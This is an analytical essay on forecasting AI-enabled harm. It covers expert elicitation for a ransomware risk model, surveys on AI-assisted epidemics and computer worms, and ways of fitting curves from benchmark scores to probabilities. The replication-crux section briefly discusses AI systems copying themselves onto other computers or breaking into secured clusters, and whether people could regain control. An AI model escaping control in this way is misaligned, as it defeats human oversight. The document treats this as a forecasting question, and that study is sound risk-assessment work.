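For the ransomware model in the cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. They call the group a convenience sample. Each round had 50 questions with four numbers per answer, so each expert had to give 200 numbers.

The experts worked through both rounds in their own time and met online in between. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the meeting and questioned the experts' reasons. The same nine people answered for every node, since thinking about one step helps with the next. The process takes weeks or months, so the team shortened it by skipping nodes with a baseline of 85% or more, where AI has little room to raise the probability. Human experts still covered only one of the nine scenarios. Language models, prompted to answer as security specialists, supplied the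 estimates for the other eight.

The longer procedure still produced some careless or puzzling answers. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same value at all five anchors for one node. This expert may have concluded that the benchmark has no bearing on the node, or may have been tired. A reader could tell which only from the expert's written reason.

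The four-part format let the team check whether experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, the team computed the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the distance grew, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts expressed almost no extra doubt when their answers were unusual. An expert who disagrees with the group can still be confident and right, so the correlation measures attention to disagreement, not accuracy.

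### Drawing the curve

Suppose that testers find an AI system whose hardest solved task has a first solve time of 180 minutes. No expert in the pilot answered at that level. The nearest anchors are at 123 minutes, where the five experts average 35.4%, and at 244 minutes, where they average 48.2%. The simplest method is a straight line between the two:

$$35.4 + \frac{180 - 123}{244 - 123} \times (48.2 - 35.4) \approx 41.4$$

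A straight line assumes that every extra minute counts the same. But a step from 10 minutes to 20 surely means more than a step from 300 to 310. On a logarithmic time scale, every doubling counts the same instead:

$$35.4 + \frac{\ln(180/123)}{\ln(244/123)} \times (48.2 - 35.4) \approx 42.5$$

One can also change the vertical scale to *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, so a line drawn on this scale stays between 0 and 100% when converted back into probabilities. A move from 98% to 99% is large on this scale because it halves the chance of failure, while a one-point move near 40% is small. Drawing the line between the two anchors in log-odds and log time gives 42.4%.

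These lines all pass exactly through the averages, which a *fitted* curve doesn't have to do. A single straight line in log-odds and log time, fitted to all five anchors by least squares, gives 46.6% at 180 minutes. It lies well above the average at 123 minutes and below the one at 330 because it can't match both the slow start and the steep finish.

| Method | Value at 180 minutes |
|---|---|
| Rounding down to the next anchor | 35.4% |
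| Straight line between neighbouring anchors | 41.4% |
| Line in log time | 42.5% |
| Line in log-odds and log time | 42.4% |
| One fitted line for all five anchors | 46.6% |

The pilot team fitted a Bayesian curve. The modeller starts with a family of possible curves and a judgment of how plausible each one is, then uses the experts' answers to update that judgment. A computer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample curves in proportion to their updated plausibility. The sample gives an average curve and a band around it.

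Murray and colleagues chose the method because it guards against reading too much into five data points and gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagree. The five answers span 2.5 points for the 7-minute task and 37 points for the 330-minute task, so such a curve follows the easy end closely and the hard end loosely. But the experts may agree at the easy end mainly because they had all just received the figure of 25%, and agreement of that kind deserves less weight than the method gives it. They say the curve shows the trend and warn against reading precise values from it, although in their conclusion Murray and colleagues consider it good enough for indicative estimates about future models.

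On the pilot's numbers, rounding a score of 180 minutes down to the anchor below, as the team did for the best systems of 2025, would lower the estimated probability by six points. Switching between any two lines joining the anchors would change it by less.

The estimates vary far more between experts than between ways of drawing the line. At 180 minutes, straight lines through each person's own answers give 31% for experts 5 and 7, 43% for expert 3, 49% for expert 1 and 52% for expert 4. That is a spread of 21 points, whereas the lines joining the anchors differ by one point, or about five if the fitted line is included. A conventional 95% interval for the panel's average would run from about 29% to 54%, and even that treats the five experts as independent. Adding ten experts would improve the result a good deal, while more work on the shape of the curve would improve it very little.

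### A dip in the middle

The average falls from 36% to 35.4% between 42 and 123 minutes, although the anchors are defined so that it cannot fall. Experts 1 and 3 lowered their answers by five and three percentage points, while experts 5 and 7 raised theirs by three and two, and expert 4 gave 45% both times. Including the partial answers of experts 2 and 6 would shrink the fall from 0.6 points to 0.2.

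Modellers can force the curve to rise or stay level. A common way is to replace two averages that are in the wrong order with their mean, here 35.7% at both anchors. Another is to adjust each expert's answers before averaging. This creates a flat stretch for experts 1 and 3 only, and the averages become 35.2% and 36.2%. At 180 minutes, the first method gives 41.6% and the second 41.9%, compared with 41.4% for the raw averages. If the curve must also be smooth, the modeller needs a method that cannot overshoot between anchors, since an ordinary smooth curve through these points may dip further than the answers do.

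Repairing each expert's answers separately seems better, because the individual answers contradict the question. But the dip also carries information. Expert 3 considered the 123-minute task hard but of limited direct use to an attacker, and expert 4 wondered whether the task's first solve time misrepresented its difficulty. If they are right, the tasks are in the wrong order for this purpose, and a curve that always rises would hide the error. The organisers could show each expert the contradiction during the discussion and ask whether to change the number or the ranking. They should also publish the unrepaired answers, as the pilot team did.

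### The order of the questions

Everyone in the pilot saw the tasks in order from easiest to hardest. Some participants said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new task. Nobody saw another order, so this pull cannot be separated from a real effect of difficulty. If the pull added two percentage points with each new task, the last anchor would be eight points too high, and about a quarter of the rise from 27% to 58.2% would come from the order alone.

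The cyberattack report has a similar puzzle. The human experts' answers implied a total risk that rose steadily with task difficulty, while the answers of experts simulated by language models sometimes implied a fall. Murray and colleagues suggest that the humans may have kept their estimates rising because they saw all the tasks together. They also raise the possibility that the language models' answers reflected how closely each task resembled the attack step, or reflected difficulty more accurately than the ranking did.

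Shuffling the tasks separately for each expert would spread the pull across all the anchors. But experts who see the hardest task first would have no sense of the scale yet, so their answers would probably contradict one another more often. The organisers could instead let everyone read all five descriptions before answering any question, then ask half the panel about the tasks from easiest to hardest and the other half from hardest to easiest. The difference between the two halves' answers would roughly measure the pull, and averaging them would cancel much of it.

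A more radical design gives each anchor to different people, so that nobody can compare tasks. This would be the cleanest test with a large panel, but with a small one, differences between people would outweigh differences between tasks. If the pilot's first group had answered only at 123 minutes and the second only at 244, the averages would have been 39% and 33%. The mapping would have implied that a more capable AI system makes success less likely, although both groups believed the opposite.

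### Past the last anchor

Between two anchors, the experts' answers limit how wrong a poorly chosen curve can be. If the curve cannot decrease, its value at 180 minutes must lie between its values at 123 and 244 minutes. Past the last anchor, it can take any value from the last answer up to 100%.

Cybench's slowest task took 24 hours and 54 minutes, about four and a half times as long as the pilot's last anchor. Extending the straight line between the last two averages to that point gives an impossible probability of 194%, or 108% if the line is drawn in log time. On the log-odds scale the results are possible, but the line through the last two anchors gives 91% and the single line fitted to all five gives 62%. At 180 minutes these two lines differed by only four points. The answers up to 330 minutes provide little basis for choosing between the extensions.

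Murray and colleagues say that modellers can interpolate and extrapolate from the anchors to get a full function. Interpolating fills in values between two situations that the experts considered, but extrapolating attributes to them an opinion about AI systems that nobody asked them to imagine. Experts 5 and 7 might have stayed near 40% however hard the task, if they believed that criminals mostly fail for reasons that the puzzles don't test. They might also have changed their minds if they had seen a system solve a day-long problem. Asking them about the hardest task would have taken another 15 minutes.

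The same difficulty exists below the first anchor, on a smaller scale. The 25% baseline is for attackers without useful AI, which corresponds to no first solve time. It can't be placed at zero minutes either, because on a log scale zero is infinitely far to the left. The modeller has to decide where help from AI begins, for instance by holding the curve at 25% up to the easiest task on the benchmark. In the pilot, the baseline and the first average are only two percentage points apart, so the decision makes little difference. It would matter more for a node where even a weak AI system helps a great deal, such as the number of phishing emails a group can write in a day.

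## Conditional forecasts of the final harm

SaferAI's experts judge one step of an attack at a time, and a computer works out the total harm from their answers. Other researchers leave out the steps. They describe the result of an evaluation and ask how likely a disaster of a stated size would then be. Writing *E* for the result and *D* for the disaster, they ask for

$$P(D \mid E)$$

Nobody has to build a chain of events or multiply probabilities, but each expert has to think through everything between a test result and a harm such as an epidemic: who would get hold of the AI system, how many of those people would want to do harm, and what would stop them.

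### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is one large study of this kind and concerns biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting surveys, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then described 13 things that AI might be able to do and asked, for each one, how the probability would change if evaluators found in the first quarter of 2026 that AI could do it.

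One of the 13 involved the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The experts had to suppose that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test. In another scenario, AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The median expert answered as follows:

| Condition | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
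|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

With the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against prompts that get around restrictions, and the law requires makers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

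In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk if half of all non-experts could make a live virus than if an AI system merely answered questions well, even though the first situation seems much closer to an epidemic. The difference may be noise in the medians. The experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that the AI system helps trained biologists too, which the influenza scenario doesn't mention.

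The Institute also asked when AI would reach these levels. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the Institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

It is tempting to conclude that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% after a match must have thought a match by early 2026 fairly unlikely, because the overall figure averages over both possibilities:

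$$P(D) = P(E)\,P(D \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(D \mid \text{not } E)$$

If this expert gives a match a 10% chance, the risk without one is 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% gives the overall risk of about 0.3%. A chance above 20% would make the risk without a match negative. If a match happens roughly as the expert imagined, the expert's forecast should rise to 1.5%. But people who expected the match in the 2030s probably pictured an AI system much stronger all round than o3. An early match could mean that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or that the test was easier.

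Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Some time after August 2025, the Institute asked 77 people for nearly the same probability. The median was again 0.3%, which suggests that forecasters did not simply move to the higher figure. The respondents were mostly superforecasters and biosecurity experts, with 17 virologists. Their question also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars, which should have raised the answer if anything. Some of them may not have heard about o3's result. Still, using the first survey to estimate o3's risk would have given a figure five times as high as this panel's.

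*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the Institute approached about 1,500 experts for the first survey and only 46 of them (3%) finished it. The Institute had warned them in the invitation that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on AI and bioweapons may well take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do, though nobody has checked.

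### Autonomous replication and the value of a question

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on a much larger disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project, which had 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100.

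One crux was whether evaluators would find that an AI system can replicate autonomously, meaning it can keep itself running by starting new copies on other computers. Such a condition needs careful wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it was enough for surviving copies to replace one that was switched off, or whether the system had to break into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would be much harder, at least for models that need specialised hardware. If evaluators find nothing by 2030, AI systems may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have tested too little to bring it out.

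The effort did little to bring the groups together. Even one of the best short-term cruxes was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

To compare such questions, the Institute uses the *value of information*: how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change a forecast of something else. The changes themselves always average out to zero, because a forecaster who expected to revise upwards on balance should do so now. The measure therefore has to use the size of each change. Information theory offers a standard way of doing this:

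$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_{e} P(e) \sum_{d} P(d \mid e)\,\ln\frac{P(d \mid e)}{P(d)}$$

Here *e* runs over the possible answers to the question, and *d* over "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The inner sum measures how far one answer would move the forecast, and the outer sum weights each answer by its probability.

Take an invented forecaster who puts the catastrophe at 3% and thinks there is a 25% chance that evaluators will find autonomous replication by 2030. If they do, the forecast rises to 6%, and if they don't, it falls to 2%. (These numbers are consistent, since 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2% = 3%.) The calculation is:

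| Answer | Probability | Catastrophe forecast | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 25% | 6% | 0.0121 |
| Not found | 75% | 2% | 0.0019 |

$$\mathrm{VOI} = 0.25 \times 0.0121 + 0.75 \times 0.0019 \approx 0.0045$$

A question that revealed the outcome itself would score 0.135, so this one provides about 3% of what there is to learn.

When a question concerns a rare event, the choice of measure can change how it ranks among questions to monitor. Suppose a second question has only a 1% chance of a "yes", but a "yes" would raise the forecast from 3% to 50%. It scores 0.011 on the logarithmic measure, about two and a half times as much as the replication question. Yet its answer would move the forecast by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the replication question.

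In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the measure to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and had them build trees leading to human extinction caused by AI before 2100, in which each branch is an event that would change the probability of what follows. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts for the resulting questions and for the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

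The ratio could be far off because it comes from eight people's predictions of how they would update. The popular questions are also a fairly weak comparison, because nobody wrote them to be informative about extinction. But part of the result can be checked in 2030, when the same people can see the answers and report whether their forecasts moved as far as they had predicted.

### Conditions about what people can do with AI

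A virology score doesn't show whether anyone can turn good answers into a virus. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming a result from an uplift study instead. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He supposes that a randomised trial has found that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel has judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

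Under these two conditions, he estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and the expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement only weakly confirms his estimates.

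Righetti reaches his estimate through a model with six parameters, so readers can see part of his reasoning. In the model, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the added people are not laboratory biologists, and he assumes that such people are less likely to try. When an expert gives only a final probability, readers can't tell whether the expert made the same adjustment, the opposite one or none.

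Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, apply the approach to malware that spreads by itself between computers and destroys or encrypts data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Both worms relied on attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* for such code, which takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. They consider it by far the hardest part of building a worm.

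The forecasts are conditional on a study at the end of 2025 finding that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI models and use them without safeguards. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in the summer of 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered again in the winter.

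The same respondents faced both kinds of question. Some questions asked how capable and how willing each class of attacker would be, and Halstead and Righetti combined the answers with their own estimates of the damage. Others asked directly about the total. The results were:

- *From the risk model.* Expected damage from the year's first major worm attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.
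- *From the direct questions.* The median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly triples. Expected damage from all such attacks in the year rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

If damage at least doubles and reaches the tens of billions, AI accounts for at least half of it, so the direct answers imply a larger effect than the model does. This difference is not evidence of which is better, because the model covers only the first attack, the direct question covers all attacks, and the respondents did not supply the model's damage figures. Halstead and Righetti treat all of these as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is about as much precision as a sample of this size allows.

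These respondents, too, seem to have expected AI to meet the condition too late. The median expert predicted 2031, and the median superforecaster 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti doubt that the condition has been met yet, because nobody has released a version without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out that an unrestricted model that capable would meet it.

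Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts under several possible results of one uplift trial, which gave a small mapping from scores to harm with trial results in place of benchmark scores. The original 2025 trial tested whether AI helps novices with three laboratory tasks. Respondents imagined a repeat in 2026 with newer models. They put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The last figure is close to the 1.25% in the Institute's earlier influenza scenario, although the tasks and most probably the people differed.

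The actual trial found no significant benefit from AI, whereas the median respondent had expected a clear one. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents evidently saw laboratory skill as one of several influences on the risk.

### What the experts still have to infer

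The Forecasting Research Institute has also used a much broader condition, the overall pace of AI progress. In its survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents supposed that progress up to 2030 would be either slow or rapid. The median expert gave a 2% probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one, where a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Because these forecasts depend on the progress of AI as a whole, a company can't use them to estimate the risk from a single new model.

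The conditions differ in how much they leave to the experts' judgment:

| Condition | Example | What the experts must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest task that AI can solve | SaferAI's cyberattack report | Whether solving it helps an attacker with one particular step |
| AI matches specialists on a test | Forecasting Research Institute, virology | Whether answers turn into practical skill, who obtains the AI system, who attacks, what stops them and how far the harm spreads |
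| Evaluators find a dangerous ability | Forecasting Research Institute, replication | Whether AI systems would use the ability, and whether people could regain control |
| A study finds that people can do more with AI | Righetti; Halstead and Righetti; Parry and colleagues | Whether attackers resemble the people in the study, how many want to attack, and how much damage follows |
| AI progress is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | Nearly everything |

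When experts are given an uplift result, they don't have to infer what people can do with an AI system from what the system can do, which is the hardest part of the technical inference. But somebody has to run the uplift study before anyone can use the forecast. The Institute could establish within a few months that o3 met the virology condition because the test already existed. For the worm condition, researchers would have to recruit moderately skilled hackers and give them three months to write dangerous code, which may be why Halstead and Righetti can only discuss whether Mythos would qualify. If a condition is close to the harm but nobody can check it, the forecast can still help a company decide what to test for, but the company can't use it to estimate the risk of next month's model.

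The studies also compare their conditional figures with different baselines. The Institute's 0.3% already includes whatever AI progress the experts expected. Halstead and Righetti's baseline assumes no further improvement in AI, and SaferAI's assumes no useful AI at all. A fivefold rise over the Institute's baseline therefore means something different from a fivefold rise over SaferAI's, even if the conditions were identical.

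### One broad question or many narrow ones

When SaferAI presented its method online, a commenter objected to asking experts about separate steps. The commenter suggested instead showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and asking them for the median yearly damage. A full description of a model's capabilities gives experts more information than two benchmark scores do, and the commenter thought that one could learn little about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview from its scores.

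The commenter expected direct questions about the total harm to do better even if both groups of experts had the same information. Multiplying separate estimates misses the links between them, such as profitable attacks drawing in more criminals, and ignores that defenders respond and easy targets run out. Experts can allow for these effects only if they judge the total. The commenter was willing to collect narrow estimates, as long as they informed a judgment about the total instead of determining it.

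Jakub Kryś, replying for SaferAI, said that experts in its workshops had found narrower questions easier to reason about, and that their answers were easier to combine. He cited a textbook on expert elicitation that lists three studies in favour of breaking a question up, but conceded that the studies date from 1988 to 1996 and may not apply to AI. He also worried that experts asked for an overall estimate would each picture a different scenario. Experts in SaferAI's pilot misread even narrow questions. Kryś also argued that an overall estimate doesn't show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which a company needs to know when it chooses safeguards.

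The commenter replied that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement. Kryś thought that the experts might instead be imagining different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent. Both explanations are possible, and the organisers could distinguish them by showing each expert the total that the model calculates from that expert's answers. An expert who rejects the total can explain whether the scenario or the arithmetic is wrong.

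Kryś conceded that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach and that the models are static. He was also unsure whether better estimates of single steps still give a better overall estimate once they are multiplied together. His strongest remaining argument is that a model shows where the risk comes from, which would hold even if direct forecasts were more accurate. The fact that experts find a question easy is weaker evidence for the approach, because people can answer an easy question confidently and wrongly. Halstead and Righetti cite research that breaking up an estimate sometimes improves it, but also that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones where data are sparse. Their compromise is to estimate only capability, willingness and damage for each class of attacker.

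The exchange combines two disagreements, one about how much experts should know about the AI system and one about how finely to divide the question. A fair experiment would vary both by assigning experts at random to four groups. Two groups would receive only benchmark results, and two would receive a full description of the system. In each pair, one group would estimate the nodes and the other would estimate the total. All four would forecast the same quantity over the same period, and the organisers would score the forecasts against what happened.

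The forecast quantity has to be something that happens often. After ten years without a major epidemic, a forecaster who had said 0.3% a year would be favored over one who had said 1.5% by odds of only 1.13 to 1, since (0.997/0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13. It would take 57 such years to reach odds of 2 to 1. Cybercrime is a better subject, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey has already asked experts to predict the losses that the FBI will record. The median prediction for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A second panel could estimate the same losses node by node. One year's total would be weak evidence, so the comparison would need several years of data and separate figures for different crimes.

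The experts who estimated nodes should also estimate the final harm directly at the end, before they see the product of their answers. If these direct estimates turned out more accurate than the products, the fault would lie in how the model combines the nodes, and more careful questions about each node would not fix it.

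## How experts reason from a score to an attacker's success

Even a narrow question about one node requires several judgments. In the pilot, an expert who read about Frog WAF, the hardest task, and answered 70% had to judge what else an AI system that could solve it could do, whether criminals could use the system, whether the system would remove the obstacle that usually stops them, and whether the victim's defences would stop them anyway. Murray and colleagues use the term *inference gap* for the distance between what a test measures and the outcome that experts must infer from it.

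Jackson and colleagues see expert elicitation partly as a way to compensate for tests that compare AI systems well but reflect real attacks poorly. They warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty onto people's opinions. The experts' written reasons show what those opinions are based on.

### From solved tasks to general skill

Unbreakable, the pilot's 123-minute task, involves reading a file through a Python program that blocks most useful characters and words. Expert 1 gave 40%, noting that people have written a great deal about escaping from restricted Python, so a system might solve the task without being able to do anything more useful. Expert 4 first gave 50%, reasoning that a system that can work within such tight restrictions could probably also help attackers spread through a network and evade its defences. The two experts disagree about how far the skill carries over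 to other tasks.

Some experts judged a task by how hard it looked to them. Expert 4 found the 244-minute task very impressive but admitted to not understanding every stage of it. Expert 3, who was bad at Java, suspected that this had made Frog WAF seem harder than it was. An expert's sense of difficulty is a doubtful guide to an AI system's general skill, since the system may have learned from far more Java than the expert has read.

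Experts have to infer the most when the task an AI system is scored on has little in common with the attack step. In the nine-expert study, extorting a payment was among the steps the experts disagreed about most. Some argued that the abilities of older AI systems rose together because they all came from the same general training, so a system that was good at programming was also good at negotiating. Newer systems get more of their training from rewards for solving problems, and they may be excellent at code without being much more persuasive.

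### From skill to help that the attacker can use

An AI system's skill helps attackers who lack that skill. On the pilot's easiest task, expert 4 reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success must already have the skills involved and would use the system mainly to check its work. The expert also reasoned that because AI systems could already solve such tasks, a large benefit should have shown up in real attacks. On the 42-minute task, expert 4 compared the system with tools criminals can already buy, which is a stricter comparison than with an unaided attacker.

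Attackers also need to know how to use the system. Expert 5 could not have solved the 244-minute task in four hours but still gave only 35%, because "building LLM tools is still hard". Benchmark testers supply a working scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and try again, but a criminal group has to find or build its own.

### From help to a completed step

Helping an attacker with one part of a step achieves little if something else stops them. Expert 1 thought a system able to solve the 42-minute task could find unknown software flaws, but would not help malware get past the security software that watches a company's computers and network. This expert's estimate fell from 55% to 45% after the discussion.

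The nine experts reasoned similarly about the number of attacker groups. Some noted that joining a ransomware operation takes money and reputation as well as skill. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could instead use old ransomware code that anyone can download. On the number of attempts, the experts mostly agreed that AI could greatly speed up finding flaws and writing attack code. They agreed less about whether groups would attack much more often, since doing so might attract unwanted attention.

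The harder BountyBench tasks are nearly the same as the step of getting into the victim's systems, because they consist of exploiting flaws that could let an attacker in. The experts thought that success at this step could approach 100%.

### From a completed step to real defences

Expert 3 thought that an AI system that can take apart a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) can very likely write one too, but that the victim's defences would probably detect it easily. In the nine-expert study, some argued that an attacker's chance of gaining administrator rights depends mostly on the victim. They reasoned that AI cannot raise the share of companies with an exploitable weakness unless it finds new flaws. Others expected large gains because most small companies configure their defences badly. An AI system's persistence can also hurt the attacker's chances, since repeated trial and error may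 set off alarms.

The victim in the pilot was an S&P 500 company, while the victim in the later study had at most 250 employees. We therefore shouldn't expect the same score to correspond to the same uplift against both.

### The pilot's two groups

Counting only the experts with complete answers, Group A in the pilot consisted of experts 1, 3 and 4, and Group B of experts 5 and 7. Their averages before and after discussing each task were:

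| First solve time of hardest task | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 44.0% | 41.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| 123 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% | 18.2 | 25.3 |
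| 330 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 32.5 | 33.7 |

Modest differences at each stage of the reasoning could produce a gap this wide. Without AI, 75% of attempts fail. Suppose that AI rescues a failing attempt only if four things hold: the skill carries over (*g*), the criminals can use it (*u*), it removes the obstacle (*c*) and the defences don't stop the result (*d*). If each letter stands for a probability, given that the earlier conditions hold, then

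$$p = 0.25 + 0.75 \times g\,u\,c\,d$$

At the hardest task, Group A's final average implies that AI turns 62% of the failing attempts into successes, and Group B's implies 17%. If the four factors are equal, each is 89% for Group A and 65% for Group B. Alternatively, the groups may agree on 89% for three factors and differ only on the fourth, which would be 89% for Group A and 25% for Group B. The pilot collected only *p*, so the estimates don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

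Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a system that solves problems they can't solve would greatly improve their chances. They also argued that the harder tasks resemble real obstacles. Companies use firewalls like the one in Frog WAF, and expert 4 had seen fairly good attackers do a lot to avoid them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) mostly argue against Group A's view in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, but two of their points give it some support. They describe the leaked playbook of Conti, a ransomware group. Its tasks include installing particular programs and running set commands, which AI could plausibly automate. Parts of a real attack may therefore be more routine than a competition puzzle. They also point out that a benchmark uses one scaffold and that attackers may develop a better one, in which case the score would understate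 what the attackers can do.

Group B argued that a competition task is an isolated problem, with a flaw planted for contestants to find and no defender reacting while they look. Real malware work involves many connected problems, so a system that solves isolated ones may barely change the outcome. The group added that few people know how to use an AI system effectively within a well-designed framework.

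Lukošiūtė and Swanda support this view with evidence from phishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write fluent emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a sharp drop that year after a provider of free web domains shut down. This suggests that criminals were not limited by their ability to write emails. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately send implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply.

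The phishing evidence shows that a capability can exist without a visible effect on crime, but it covers early models and little more than a year. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. By the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite cases in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers. A shortage of people who can use AI well may also be temporary, because one skilled programmer can build a tool that many others use.

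The two groups may also have had different criminals in mind. One of the nine experts' discussions centred on which criminals to consider, because AI might help weak groups a great deal but do very little for strong ones, which may carry out most of the attacks. The experts noted that just eight sellers account for 80% of all listings offering access to hacked companies, and thought that activity among ransomware affiliates was probably similarly concentrated.

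Suppose that eight weak groups make 50 attempts each per year and succeed at a step 30% of the time, while two strong groups make 800 attempts each and succeed 60% of the time. AI then brings the weak groups up to 60% and does nothing for the strong ones:

| Average success rate | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group counts equally | 36% | 60% | 24 points |
| Every attempt counts equally | 54% | 60% | 6 points |

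An expert who pictures a typical group will report four times the uplift of one who pictures a typical attack. The risk equation multiplies the success rate by the total number of attempts, so the rate should be an average over attempts. A question about "a cybercrime group" doesn't make clear that experts should estimate this average.

### Did the discussions cause the split?

Murray and colleagues say the groups separately converged on two different lines of reasoning, but the estimates converged little within any single discussion. The gap between the groups' estimates narrowed slightly during each of the first three discussions, then widened by about seven points in the fourth and one point in the fifth, for a net increase of three points. Most of the 34-point gap appeared when the experts wrote down their first answers to a new task.

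Earlier discussions could still have influenced those first answers. On Frog WAF, expert 5 cited the discussion as a reason to pay more attention to whether a task represents a real network and less to whether it is hard. The expert had evidently adopted this standard from the group and applied it before the next discussion began. Only the first answers for the easiest task came before any discussion of the tasks, and the groups had little to disagree about on that task.

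Some evidence suggests that the difference existed early on. The gap was already 15.5 points in the first answers to the 42-minute task, when each group had discussed only one task. Chance could also have produced the split. If five people with fixed opinions are randomly divided into groups of three and two, the two with the lowest estimates will form the smaller group one time in ten.

However, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, took part in the pilot, and the organisers put colleagues in different groups. Each group therefore probably began with someone sympathetic to Group B's argument, although that person may not be among the five whose answers count. The discussions may have widened an existing difference, but we can't tell from the pilot by how much. The organisers could have measured this by collecting private answers to all five tasks before anyone spoke.

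If competition tasks are weak evidence about malware work, the true uplift could be smaller than even the two experts in Group B thought. Their estimates are therefore not a lower bound, though Murray and colleagues suggest treating them as a conservative one.

### Odd answers and shared errors

The nine-expert study gave people far more time, but its odd answers still raise doubts about how they reasoned from score to outcome. Taken literally, the estimate at a third of the baseline means that AI makes the criminals much worse at their work. The expert may have believed this, but more probably overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and these models predicted that the AI of 2025 would hinder elite spies and sometimes mislead them.

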